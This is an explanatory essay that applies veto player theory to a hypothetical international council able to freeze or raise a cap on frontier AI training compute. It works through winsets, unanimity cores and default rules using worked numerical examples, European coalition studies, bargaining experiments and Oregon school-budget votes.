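# Veto player theory and the stability of a pause on frontier AI scale-up

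## What a pause on AI scale-up is, and what a veto player is

Veto player theory is a branch of political science that predicts how far a policy can move when several actors must all consent to a change. These actors, called veto players, may be presidents, chambers of a parliament, parties in a coalition or, in an international body, whole states. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory in the 1990s to compare national governments, and later applied it to the European Union. It fits any body that works by consent, including a hypothetical international council that would have to approve any increase in the computing power allowed for training the most advanced AI systems. If such a council froze that amount, whether and how long the freeze held would depend a good deal on who could block a change and what they wanted.

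### Computing power and the cap

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the model, a computer runs trillions of fragments of text through it, repeatedly measuring how far the output is from the desired one and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Frontier training runs are the largest at any given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, carry them out on huge numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

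The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter per fragment of text. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on twenty trillion fragments (2 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later stages, in which the model is trained on tasks by trial and error, add to this total.

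This measure appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer can work out the FLOP budget before a run starts, but learns what the model can do only during the run or afterwards. The chips are also physical objects that fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Computation roughly tracks what people worry about, because developers who used more of it have generally got more capable models. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, described the industry's discovery as a way to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence".

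The number of training operations is still an imperfect measure, because a better training method gets more out of the same number. Other measures are also possible. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht points out that companies would first have to agree on whether a slower pace means limiting what models can do, limiting computing power, or limiting how much a company spends on building new systems as opposed to running existing ones.

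A cap on computing power is convenient for theory because it makes each policy a position on a line. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap at or below 10²⁷ is a pause, because no developer may go beyond what the frontier has already reached. Raising the cap to 2 × 10²⁷ is a modest scale-up, and raising it to 10²⁸ is a large one. Having no cap is the far end of the line.

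A pause in this sense would still allow AI research, and companies could keep training models up to the cap and selling them. It differs from a slowdown, in which the cap keeps moving along the line, but late or in small steps. Under a pause, the cap stays where it is. The difference matters to some of the people asking for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that AI developers must slow down, yet calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not propose the cap described here.

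### The imagined council and the talks of late 2026

In outline, delegates of the member states would meet as a council with a cap already in force and vote on proposals to change it. If the treaty requires unanimity, every member can block a change. If only some members have a veto, like the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, the others can argue and vote but cannot block a change alone. If a simple majority is enough, no single state can block a change.

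No such council exists. In 2026 much of the public pressure for limits came from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI deliberately. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month without a major breakthrough, but they agreed to open a communication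 channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The channel lets each government warn the other but gives neither a say over how much computing power the other's companies use. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). American labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but on 2 December VandeHei and Allen still counted no new US laws and no real enforcement.

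### Where the idea of a veto player comes from

Veto player theory began as a criticism of how political scientists compared countries. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) observed that they relied on paired categories: presidential or parliamentary systems, one chamber or two, two parties or many. These pairs made it hard to compare a presidential country with one chamber and many parties to a parliamentary country with two chambers and two parties. Countries also differ in several respects at once, so a single case is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. For example, Juan Linz blamed the breakdown of democracy in Chile on the presidential system, Donald Horowitz blamed it on the plurality rule for electing the president, and the case fits both explanations.

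Tsebelis proposed comparing all political systems by their capacity to produce policy change, and explaining that capacity by identifying the veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. His book *Veto Players* (2002) groups the United States with Italy, because in both several actors must agree before a law changes, and Britain with Greece, because each has only one such actor. Sorting countries by party system would instead put Britain with the United States. The book's central claim is that large departures from existing policy become impossible when veto players are many, want very different things, and are each internally united. A later section uses geometry to explain how the number of veto players and the distance between them combine.

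Veto player theory predicts that many veto players with different aims will keep policy where it is, but not that a lone veto player will change it. If one state on a council alone decided the cap, it could drop a pause overnight or keep it for thirty years, and the theory would be little help in predicting which.

Tsebelis distinguishes two sources of veto power. Institutional veto players get it from a constitution. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president. Partisan veto players get it from how parties align. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, imagines a parliament of five parties with a fifth of the seats each. If any three can combine to pass any bill, no party is indispensable, and the parliament as a whole counts as one collective veto player. If parties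 1, 2 and 3 instead form a lasting government, each of them can block a bill by withdrawing its support. There are then three veto players instead of one, and the range of possible changes shrinks, even though the constitution is the same.

The same could happen on a council. The states given a formal veto by its treaty would be its institutional veto players. But if a fixed bloc of states supplied every majority, each member needed for that majority would also hold a veto, even though the treaty didn't list it.

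A veto can also disappear, because it depends on the procedure being used as well as on the person who holds it. While the Socialist François Mitterrand was president of France, a right-wing parliamentary majority tried to make policy by government ordinance, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto.

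Another of Tsebelis's examples, the Council of Ministers of the European Union, is the closest to the imagined council. For years, an understanding known as the Luxembourg compromise had made unanimity the norm there, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority, a set share of votes well above half. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. Tsebelis credits the fall in the number of veto players, from every government to one collective body. That is plausible, but the case alone cannot establish it, since the governments gave up their vetoes largely because they wanted the single market, and they might have passed some of those laws under the old rule.

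### Four terms and a thermostat

Three flatmates share a thermostat and have agreed to change it only if all three consent. Their *ideal points*, the policies each would choose alone, are 18, 20 and 22 degrees. The thermostat is now set to 19, which is the *status quo*, the policy currently in force. The flatmate who prefers 18 refuses anything warmer and the other two refuse anything cooler, so the setting stays at 19 even though it is nobody's favourite. *Policy stability* is the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo, and here it is as high as it can be because no change would get all three to consent.

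Suppose next that the landlord has programmed the heating to drop to 16 degrees on 1 October unless all three sign a note asking for something else. The status quo on 30 September is still 19. But the *reversion point*, which is what applies if they reach no decision, is now 16, and all three dislike it. If each prefers whatever is nearest to their own ideal, the flatmate who likes 18 would rather have 19, or even 19.5, than 16. They could now agree on a temperature above 19, although their tastes and vetoes haven't changed.

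In most legislatures the distinction between the status quo and the default outcome hardly matters, because a bill that fails leaves the old law in place. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that the default outcome is the more exact starting point, but uses "status quo" because the two usually coincide. The footnote cites Herbert Döring's study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which parliaments took a final vote against the status quo 73 percent of the time. Treating the two as the same is riskier for a pause on AI. A treaty might keep the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP until the council votes to change it, or it might let the cap lapse after three years. The status quo is the same under both rules while the cap is in force, but a deadlocked council would preserve the pause under the first rule and let it end under the second.

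On the council, ideal points would be caps instead of temperatures. A government that feared losing control of AI might put its ideal point at the present frontier or lower, while one that expected to win a race would put it far above. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins!", quoted by Forlini, fits the second outlook. These positions can shift. Singer, in the exchange with Leicht, attributes Beijing's rejection of a slowdown to rivalry with the United States and thinks Beijing's position may soften as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

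The term "policy stability" is descriptive and doesn't imply approval. Tsebelis remarks that people who like the status quo will like stability and people who dislike it will not. For example, he argues that having many veto players keeps budget deficits at their existing level, which was high in Italy and low in Switzerland. He was replying to some economists who had argued that divided government causes deficits.

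The status quo in late 2026 is that no international cap on AI scale-up exists. If a pause needs the consent of several governments with different aims, veto player theory predicts that it will be hard to start. Once a pause is in force with no expiry date, the same vetoes make it harder to end.

The pause might then persist because at least one member vetoes each proposal to raise the cap. The cap might instead rise in steps, to 2 × 10²⁷ and later to 10²⁸, as members find increases they can all accept. Or the pause might end, by a vote, by the lapse of a deadline, or because a member stops complying. Tsebelis gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. In national politics, governments that cannot change policy tend to fall, some presidential regimes give way to military rule, and judges and officials begin to make the decisions that legislators could not. Which outcome to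 expect from a council on AI depends on who holds a veto, how far apart their ideal points lie, and what rule applies when they fail to agree.

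## How the number and disagreement of veto holders limit what can be approved

When a council needs unanimity to raise the cap, the member who wants the smallest increase sets the limit. Adding a member with a veto can therefore block any increase on one council and change nothing on another, depending on how small an increase the new member wants compared with the existing members.

### What one member will accept

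We can write each cap as an exponent of ten, so 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 for 10²⁵. Each step of 1 is a tenfold increase. Let q be the reversion point, the cap that applies if the council decides nothing, and let x be a member's ideal point. Suppose the member cares only about the distance between the cap and x, so a cap that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same distance.

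If q lies below x, the member gains from any cap that is closer to x than q is, so it accepts any cap between q and 2x − q. The upper limit is as far above x as q is below it, so the member is no better off there than at q. With q at 24 and x at 25, for example, the member would prefer a tenfold increase but would accept a ninetyfold one, because even that is slightly closer to its ideal than no increase.

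### Three members with a veto

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁴ FLOP (real frontier runs use far more) and the treaty caps training runs at that level until the council changes the cap. The reversion point and the status quo are then both 24.

Three states hold a veto. State A is cautious, with an ideal point of 24.5, about three times the present cap. State B's ideal point is 25.5, and state C's is 27, a thousand times the present cap. By the formula, A accepts caps up to 25, B up to 27 and C up to 30. The *winset*, the set of caps that all three prefer to the reversion point, therefore runs from 24 to 25. The council can approve up to a tenfold increase, and only A's veto prevents a larger one. If two votes out of three were enough, B and C could raise the cap as high as 27 without A.

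The agenda setter, the member who writes the proposal that the others accept or reject, determines where in the winset the cap ends up. If A writes it, A proposes 24.5 and the others agree, because they prefer a threefold increase to none. If B or C writes it, the proposal is 25 or slightly less, since A gains nothing at exactly 25.

The *unanimity core* is the set of caps that the council cannot change by unanimous consent. Here it runs from 24.5 to 27, the lowest ideal point to the highest. From any cap in that range, A vetoes an increase and C vetoes a decrease, because each would move the cap further from what that state wants. The original cap of 24 can change because it lies outside the core. Whichever state writes the first proposal, the new cap is either 24.5 or about 25, both of which are in the core. As long as the states' preferences and the voting rule stay the same, the cap then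 stays where it is, and C gets at most about a tenfold increase instead of the thousandfold increase it wanted.

The winset is more sensitive to assumptions than the core. If A minded each step above its ideal point twice as much as a step below, it would refuse any cap above 24.75, which would limit the increase to about 5.6 times instead of ten. The core would still begin at 24.5, because A opposes every increase beyond its ideal point, however strongly it feels.

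### What a fourth member changes

Suppose now that a fourth state joins with a veto of its own. The effect depends entirely on where its ideal point lies.

| Members with a veto | Winset | Largest increase | Unanimity core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (24.5), B (25.5), C (27) | 24 to 25 | 10 times | 24.5 to 27 |
| A, B, C and a state at 26 | 24 to 25 | 10 times | 24.5 to 27 |
| A, B, C and a state at 24.1 | 24 to 24.2 | about 1.6 times | 24.1 to 27 |
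| A, B, C and a state at 24 | empty | none | 24 to 27 |
| A, B, C and a state at 23.5 | empty | none | 23.5 to 27 |

A state at 26 accepts caps up to 28, so it never refuses an increase that A would have accepted. Adding its veto therefore doesn't change which caps the council can approve. Under Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, a veto player whose ideal point lies between those of the others doesn't make policy more stable, so anyone predicting the outcome can ignore it.

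A state at 24.1 accepts nothing above 24.2, which cuts the largest possible increase from tenfold to about 1.6-fold. A state at 24 already has its preferred cap, so it vetoes every change. A state at 23.5 wants a lower cap and would accept anything from 23 to 24, but the other three refuse every reduction.

In general, the largest increase the council can approve is twice as far along the line as the increase its most cautious member wants. Adding forty states with preferred positions between 24.5 and 27 would not change the result, but adding a single state at 24 would block every increase. When preferences lie on one line, adding veto players can change the result only if they widen the range of preferences.

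A larger council is still more likely to include a state that is hard to satisfy. If each state independently had a one in ten chance of wanting no increase at all, a council of three would have a 27 percent chance of including at least one such state, and a council of ten would have a 65 percent chance. Allies tend to think alike, so their views are not independent and the true difference would probably be smaller.

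The effect of a wider spread also depends on which end of the line it is added to. A new member at 30 would stretch the core from 24.5–27 to 24.5–30, but the winset would still run from 24 to 25, because only the lowest ideal point limits an increase when the cap is below everyone's ideal point. The highest ideal point is the only limit on a reduction when the cap is above everyone's. If the cap stood at 28 without the new member, C would refuse to go below 26 however much A wanted to.

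Tsebelis's claim that stability depends on the distance between the two extremes is therefore about averages over many possible starting points. Averages suit comparisons of national laws because, as Tsebelis points out, a new law on workers' health may replace pieces of several older laws, and it is hard to say in advance where the status quo was. A pause is simpler because everyone knows the cap in force. Its opponents need to know how much the most cautious veto holder would allow, and that limit stays the same even if another veto holder wants a millionfold increase.

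The absorption rule also holds when a council decides several things at once, such as the cap and the number of inspections a year. With two issues, each member's ideal point lies on a plane. If there are three members and each judges proposals by their straight-line distance from that member's ideal point, the unanimity core is the triangle between the three points. Tsebelis proves by contradiction that adding a fourth member inside this triangle changes nothing. Suppose the three original members prefer some proposal to the status quo, but the fourth prefers the status quo. Then the line equally far from the proposal and the status quo has the three original members on the proposal's side and the fourth on the other. This is impossible, because if all three corners of a triangle are on one side of a straight line, the whole triangle is too.

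A small winset also leaves the agenda setter with less to decide. In the council of three, the proposal is 24.5 if A writes it and 25 if C does, and the second cap is about three times the first. After a state at 24.1 joins, that state would propose 24.1 and C would propose 24.2, a difference of about 26 percent. The cap may not rise at all. Tsebelis argues that if changing a policy itself takes effort, the members won't replace it with one that is only slightly different, and delegates might not go through months of negotiation for a 1.6-fold increase.

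### Tests on European governments

Political scientists have mostly tested the theory on coalition governments, treating each party as a veto player and its position on a left–right scale as its ideal point. If the theory is right, a government should pass fewer important laws the further apart its outermost parties are, and the parties between them should make no difference.

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He found 75, or about five per country, and governments with a wider ideological range produced fewer. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, puts the difference between the most divided government and a single-party one at about one law, which is a fair amount given how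 few laws there were. But he also points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these lasted a very long time, so they had longer to pass laws.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They read more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and governments, and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen countries over twenty years. They counted concrete measures, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, but not general remarks, such as that a government had begun to fight unemployment. They used election manifestos to place each party on a left–right scale, then compared the number of reforms in each country and year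 with the distance between the leftmost and rightmost governing parties, controlling for recessions, elections and lasting differences between countries.

Across all governments, the distance between the parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms, but it had a clear effect in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. The predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year in the most united of these cabinets to about 14 in the most divided.

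This pattern makes sense if the theory is right about vetoes and Tsebelis was wrong about who holds them. When a coalition includes more parties than it needs for a majority, the other members can outvote a surplus party. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so some of the real veto holders are outside the cabinet. Tsebelis had argued that every governing party still counts as a veto player, because overruling a partner is politically damaging and because minority governments tend to sit in the centre, where they can find support on either side. The data go against this claim. The pattern could also be a chance result of dividing the data into many groups, but that is less likely because Tsebelis's own 1999 results had already shown a significant effect for minimal winning cabinets and for no other type.

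A council that decides by unanimity is most like a minimal winning cabinet, since both need the consent of every member. But parties in a coalition choose their partners and share an interest in staying in office, whereas the members of an AI council might be military rivals. Both studies also counted reforms without measuring how far each one moved policy, which is the distance the geometry is about. A divided cabinet that passed fourteen sweeping reforms would look less active by this count than a united one that passed twenty-one small ones.

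Angelova and colleagues also found that the wish for change mattered about as much as the obstacles to it. In their simplest model, governments passed about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also passed more when their views differed a lot from their predecessors'. On the line, the wish for change is the distance between the status quo and the members' ideal points. When that distance is large, the winset is large even if the members disagree.

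Other tests have given mixed results. Tsebelis and Eric Chang found that the budgets of nineteen rich countries changed less when veto players were further apart. Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in a study of whether seventeen industrialised democracies ratified 52 conventions of the International Labour Organization. Boockmann's study is closer to the case of international agreements, although its veto players are domestic parties deciding whether to join a treaty, not states negotiating its terms.

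### Delay when agreement is possible

A winset contains the caps that all members would accept, but it does not indicate how long they will take to agree on one. Miller and Vanberg studied this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 students at Oxford. In each of fifteen periods, groups of three had £20 to divide. Every student proposed a division, the group voted on all three proposals, and a computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes out of three in half of the sessions and all three in the other half.

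The players got nothing if they never agreed, so any division that gave everyone something was better for all of them than failure. The standard theory of such games predicts that the first proposal passes under either rule, but 87 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because three people are harder to satisfy than two. But individual students were also harder to satisfy under unanimity. In theory, a player who turned down an offer could expect about 30 percent of the money from the next round. When offered about that much, students said no 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent of the time under majority rule. For better offers, the rule made no difference. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a player who says no under majority rule risks being left out of the next deal. That risk was real,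 since more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one player nothing. Under unanimity no one can be left out, so holding out is less risky. The evidence for the overall gap is not very strong (a p-value of 0.04), and the test treats votes as independent although the same students voted repeatedly.

Miller and Vanberg's follow-up with 101 students, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), varied group size and made delay more expensive by halving the money after each failed round. Under unanimity, 74 percent of first-round proposals passed in groups of three and 67 percent in groups of seven. Under majority rule, the figures were 88 and 75 percent. Miller and Vanberg had expected adding players to hinder agreement more under unanimity than under majority rule, but it didn't.

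The effect of group size is consistent with the claim that the number of veto holders matters only through the spread of their preferences. When people divide money, each wants all of it, so no player's ideal point lies between those of the others. The absorption rule therefore never applies, and every newcomer adds disagreement. When states choose a single cap, a newcomer's preferred cap may well lie between those of the others, in which case it adds no disagreement.

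The experiments suggest that a pause could outlast the point at which every member would accept an increase. In the council of three, A and C both gain from any cap between 24 and 25, but A prefers 24.5 and C prefers 25, so each has a reason to hold out. How much the delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. In the experiments, waiting only destroyed money, whereas a council might learn something about the risks while it argued. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, a study of bargaining over a sum that can grow as well as shrink, distinguishes delay that has no expected gain from the opposite mistake of agreeing too early. It cites a proof by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo that majority rule is prone to agreement that comes too early.

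### Objections to the theory

Ganghof regards it as common sense that veto power matters, and argues that the hard part is knowing who the veto players are and what they want. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from what people do. If they infer them from the decision they are trying to explain, the explanation is circular. Suppose the council of three rejected an increase to 26. An observer could say afterwards that some member's ideal point must have been below 25. That would fit the facts, but the observer could explain any other result in the same way.

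The same goes for identifying veto players. A British government with a secure majority should have been able to reform pensions as it liked, yet it made concessions. Giuliano Bonoli explained this by treating parts of the government as separate players. Ganghof objects that the ministers may have changed their minds about how much the reform would hurt them. In the United States, the political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when one party held the presidency and both chambers as when power was divided, which seems to count against the theory. Tsebelis replied that the minority party in the Senate can usually block a bill even under one-party control, because ending debate takes three-fifths of the votes. His answer is reasonable, but he gave it after seeing Mayhew's result.

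Ganghof's example of shifting beliefs bears more directly on AI. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other countries cut theirs, including Australia and New Zealand under Labour governments that did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis argued that governments with few veto players can respond quickly to a shock. Ganghof asks why left-wing parties wanted the cuts at all, and answers that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what high tax rates would do to their economies. If the shock persuaded ministers, it may have persuaded the other veto players too, in which case their number would hardly matter. The Australian Senate also had a veto, yet the cuts passed. A frightening accident with an AI system might likewise move every council member's ideal point at once. Whether preferences shift in this way matters a great deal once the council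 votes repeatedly.

Ganghof doubts that Tsebelis's statistical test could have refuted the theory. If the results had contradicted it, he thinks, researchers would have blamed the crude left–right scores. He concludes that the theory may be better seen as a coherent framework than as a testable one. Angelova and colleagues partly answer him. They measured parties' positions from manifestos, separately from the reforms, and reported that the general prediction failed. They then found support for a narrower version by changing who counts as a veto player. Ganghof worries about this sort of flexibility, but they had theoretical grounds for the change, and earlier results pointed the same way.

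Ganghof's first problem, identifying who holds a veto, would be fairly mild for an AI council because the treaty would list the members and specify which of them have one. However, a state that depended heavily on a more powerful ally might not dare to use its veto. Finding out what the members want would be no easier than usual.

### When a vote is about more than the cap

The formula assumes that a member judges a proposal only by its policy and accepts any improvement, however small. But politicians also care about how a vote makes them look. An opposition party may reject a bill that it mildly prefers to the existing law, because voters would credit the government.

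Ganghof describes this with a *sacrifice ratio*, the greatest distance from its ideal point that an actor will tolerate in a new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. An actor that cares only about policy has a ratio of 1. Opposition parties often have a ratio below 1 because they want a substantial gain before they will help the government. A small coalition partner that is keen to stay in office may have a ratio above 1 and accept slight losses. The ratio also depends on a party's circumstances. Small parties in the Australian Senate were easier to deal with than a large opposition party would have been, because they had no chance of forming a government themselves and worried about looking obstructive.

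With a sacrifice ratio s, the highest cap that a member accepts becomes x + s(x − q), and the lowest becomes x − s(x − q). In the council of three, with the cap at 24 and a ratio of 0.6 for every state, A now accepts caps from 24.2 to 24.8, and C accepts caps from 25.2 to 28.8. All three states want a higher cap, but these ranges don't overlap, so no increase can get all three votes. A finds anything above 24.8 too dangerous, and C would rather have no agreement than endorse a small increase. The basic model rules out this kind of deadlock, in which a pause could survive even though no member wanted it.

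The opposite can also happen. If A had a ratio of 1.2, perhaps because it valued good relations with C, it would accept caps up to 25.1, slightly beyond the point where the policy itself made it worse off. States can also win each other's consent by making concessions on other subjects. Ganghof notes that Tsebelis's model excludes such concessions, and a later section discusses them.

### How far apart governments stand on limiting AI

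Applying this analysis to a real council requires knowing the ideal points of its likely members, and the public record offers little more than a rough ordering. Taken at face value, the American and Chinese rejections of a slowdown suggest ideal points some way above the present frontier, and the British call for an international agreement suggests a lower one, but none of these statements specifies a cap.

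If that ordering is right, who gets a veto would matter more than the gap between the United States and China. This example again assumes a frontier at 10²⁷ FLOP, with hypothetical ideal points of 28.5 for the United States, 28 for China and 27.1 for Britain. If only the United States and China had vetoes, they could raise the cap to as much as 29, or 100 times the frontier. If Britain also had one, the limit would be 27.2, or about 1.6 times the frontier. Moving the American ideal point from 28.5 to 30 would change neither limit.

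But there is good reason not to take the statements at face value, because a government that refuses to slow down may only be refusing to do so alone. Its ideal point on the council is the cap it would choose for every member, including its rivals. That cap could be much lower than the limit it would accept for its own companies while others carried on. Singer's view that rivalry with the United States lies behind Beijing's position fits this reading. A public refusal therefore doesn't show whether a government opposes all limits or would welcome one that applied to everyone.

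Governments also state their positions with later bargaining in mind. Miller and Vanberg point out that under unanimity, negotiators gain by seeming tough, because the others then have to offer them more. A state that wanted a threefold increase might say it would accept nothing less than a hundredfold one. A cautious state might say it opposed any increase, hoping to get stricter inspections in return for its vote.

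Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes actors want from the policies they favour as a means to them, and beliefs connect the two. Washington, Beijing and London presumably all want to avoid losing control of AI, but they may disagree about how much computing power creates that risk, or about whether a cap would help. When China's foreign ministry dismisses the American debate as fear-mongering, it is expressing, or at least professing, a belief about the danger. Such a belief could change with new evidence much faster than a basic interest would. The ministry may also be speaking mainly to an audience at home.

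Vague evidence about the most cautious member's position is especially unhelpful, because the largest increase that can pass is twice as far along the line as the one that member wants. If analysts place its ideal point one unit too high, they will overestimate the largest possible increase by two units. They cannot place a government that precisely from a speech in favour of guardrails. The limits that a government already imposes on its own companies would be better evidence, because the government gives something up by imposing them and analysts could observe them before the council voted.

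## What happens when the council reaches no decision

In the council of three, state A can limit the increase only because the treaty keeps the cap of 24 in force until all three states vote to change it. If the treaty let the cap expire on a set date, or raised it every year on a schedule, the same states with the same vetoes would end up with very different caps.

### One offer and a fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account of how a default shapes a decision. The paper is about local votes on public spending. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and the residents vote yes or no. Nobody else can put a rival budget on the ballot. If the proposal fails, spending goes to a level the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

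They assume that the superintendent wants the largest budget that can pass, perhaps out of a sincere belief in schooling or enjoyment of running a big agency. Residents vote for whichever of the two budget levels they prefer, and the superintendent knows their preferences.

Suppose the resident whose vote decides the result would like to spend $900 per pupil, and judges budgets by their distance from that figure. If a failed vote leaves spending at $700, this resident will accept anything up to $1,100, for the same reason that state A could accept a cap of 25. If it leaves spending at $500, the limit rises to $1,300, and if it leaves no money at all, the limit is $1,800. The further the fallback is below $900, the larger the budget the superintendent can get passed. If the fallback is already $900 or higher, no larger budget can pass, and the superintendent has to accept the fallback.

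Most voters can therefore be better off when the superintendent may raise some taxes without asking them, because the right to refuse every tax is worth little to people who would lose their schools by using it. Romer and Rosenthal gave a similar warning about the "sunset" laws that Congress was then considering, under which government programmes would be reviewed every five years. Supporters hoped the reviews would remove waste, but where most legislators were unwilling to lose a programme, the threat of its ending would help the agency that asked for the money. An expiry date on a pause could likewise strengthen whoever writes the proposal to renew it, even if the drafters added the date only to force a review.

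The fallback also affects whose consent matters. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and two of three voters must approve the cost. The better the old bridge is, the less the department can spend on a new one. As the old bridge improves, which voter sets the limit changes four times, and it is often not the voter with the middle preference.

### School budgets in Oregon

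Oregon was a good place to test this. A school district there could levy a certain amount without a vote and needed the voters' approval for anything more. The amount was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their current residents or superintendents. In many districts it was zero.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied votes in 111 of these districts in 1971. They estimated that schools needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to stay open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax burden and family size. The threat of closure was real, because failed votes had closed the schools in some districts for several months.

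Above the threshold, the results fit the simple 1978 model less well. The model predicts that a higher fallback leads to a lower proposal, but a fallback 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal almost 2 percent higher. Romer and Rosenthal had by then shown that the relationship can be positive or negative if the superintendent doesn't know who will vote. That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute in this range. The Oregon figures support the claim that an intolerable fallback gives the proposer power more strongly than the claim that every small change in the fallback matters.

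Voters could also be offered a budget more than once. The budget passed at the first vote in 69 districts, at the second in 25, at the third in 13 and at the fourth in four. In the 42 districts where the first vote failed, 16 superintendents proposed exactly the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues suggest that parents who feared a closure turned out in greater numbers for later votes, and that some opponents may have changed their minds. Council members might likewise give in to a proposal they had already rejected as the expiry of a cap approached.

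The best evidence comes from a rule change in Oregon. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat.

Proposers don't always use all their power. Using data from 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, Romer and colleagues found that large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximising superintendent, while small ones proposed something closer to what the middle voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon between 1981 and 1986, likewise reports that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more than voters wanted. Perhaps a superintendent in a small town has more to lose by making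 enemies. An AI council would also be a small group whose members had to keep dealing with one another, so its agenda setter might ask for less than it could get.

### Three defaults for the council of three

The council's three members have ideal points of 24.5 (A), 25.5 (B) and 27 (C). As long as the cap stays at 24 when the council reaches no decision, the new cap is 24.5 if A writes the proposal and 25 if C does.

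Suppose instead that the cap expires on a fixed date unless the council renews or replaces it. After it expired, no legal limit would apply, but chips, electricity and money would still limit the size of training runs. If developers could reach 28, ten thousand times the present cap, the reversion point would be 28, while the status quo would still be 24.

All three states think 28 is too high, so they could agree on a lower cap. But C's ideal is 27, only one step below 28, so it would rather have no cap than one below 26. B would accept any cap from 23 to 28, and A any cap from 21 to 28. The three can therefore agree only on a cap of 26 or higher. A or B would propose 26, or slightly above it, and C would propose 27.

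C has replaced A as the decisive member. A still holds a veto, but if it refuses a cap of 27, it gets 28. C, which prefers the lapse, can block any proposal to renew the pause. The cap rises at least a hundredfold, although every member has the same preferences and voting rights as in the first case.

| If the council does not agree | Caps that all three accept | Who sets the limit | Result if A proposes | Result if C proposes |
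|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap of 24 stands | 24 to 25 | A | 24.5 | 25 |
| The cap lapses and training runs reach 28 | 26 to 28 | C | 26 | 27 |
| The cap rises by 0.5 a year | Only the scheduled cap, until the schedule passes 27 | C | Climbs to 27, then returns to 26.5 | Climbs to 27 and stops |

A rise of 0.5 a year slightly more than triples the cap. In the first year the scheduled cap is 24.5, which is A's ideal, so A vetoes anything faster. In the second year it is 25, and A would like to stop, but C vetoes that because each step brings the cap closer to C's ideal of 27. B also wants to stop after the third year, when the cap reaches its ideal of 25.5, but C can still veto. After six years the cap is at 27, a thousand times its starting level, though the council has not approved any increase. The next step would take it to 27.5, which all three dislike, so they finally agree to stop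 the rise. If A writes that proposal, it can lower the cap to 26.5, which C would accept to avoid 27.5.

This calculation assumes that delegates compare each proposal only with the next year's cap. Delegates who looked further ahead might agree sooner, a possibility covered in the later discussion of repeated votes.

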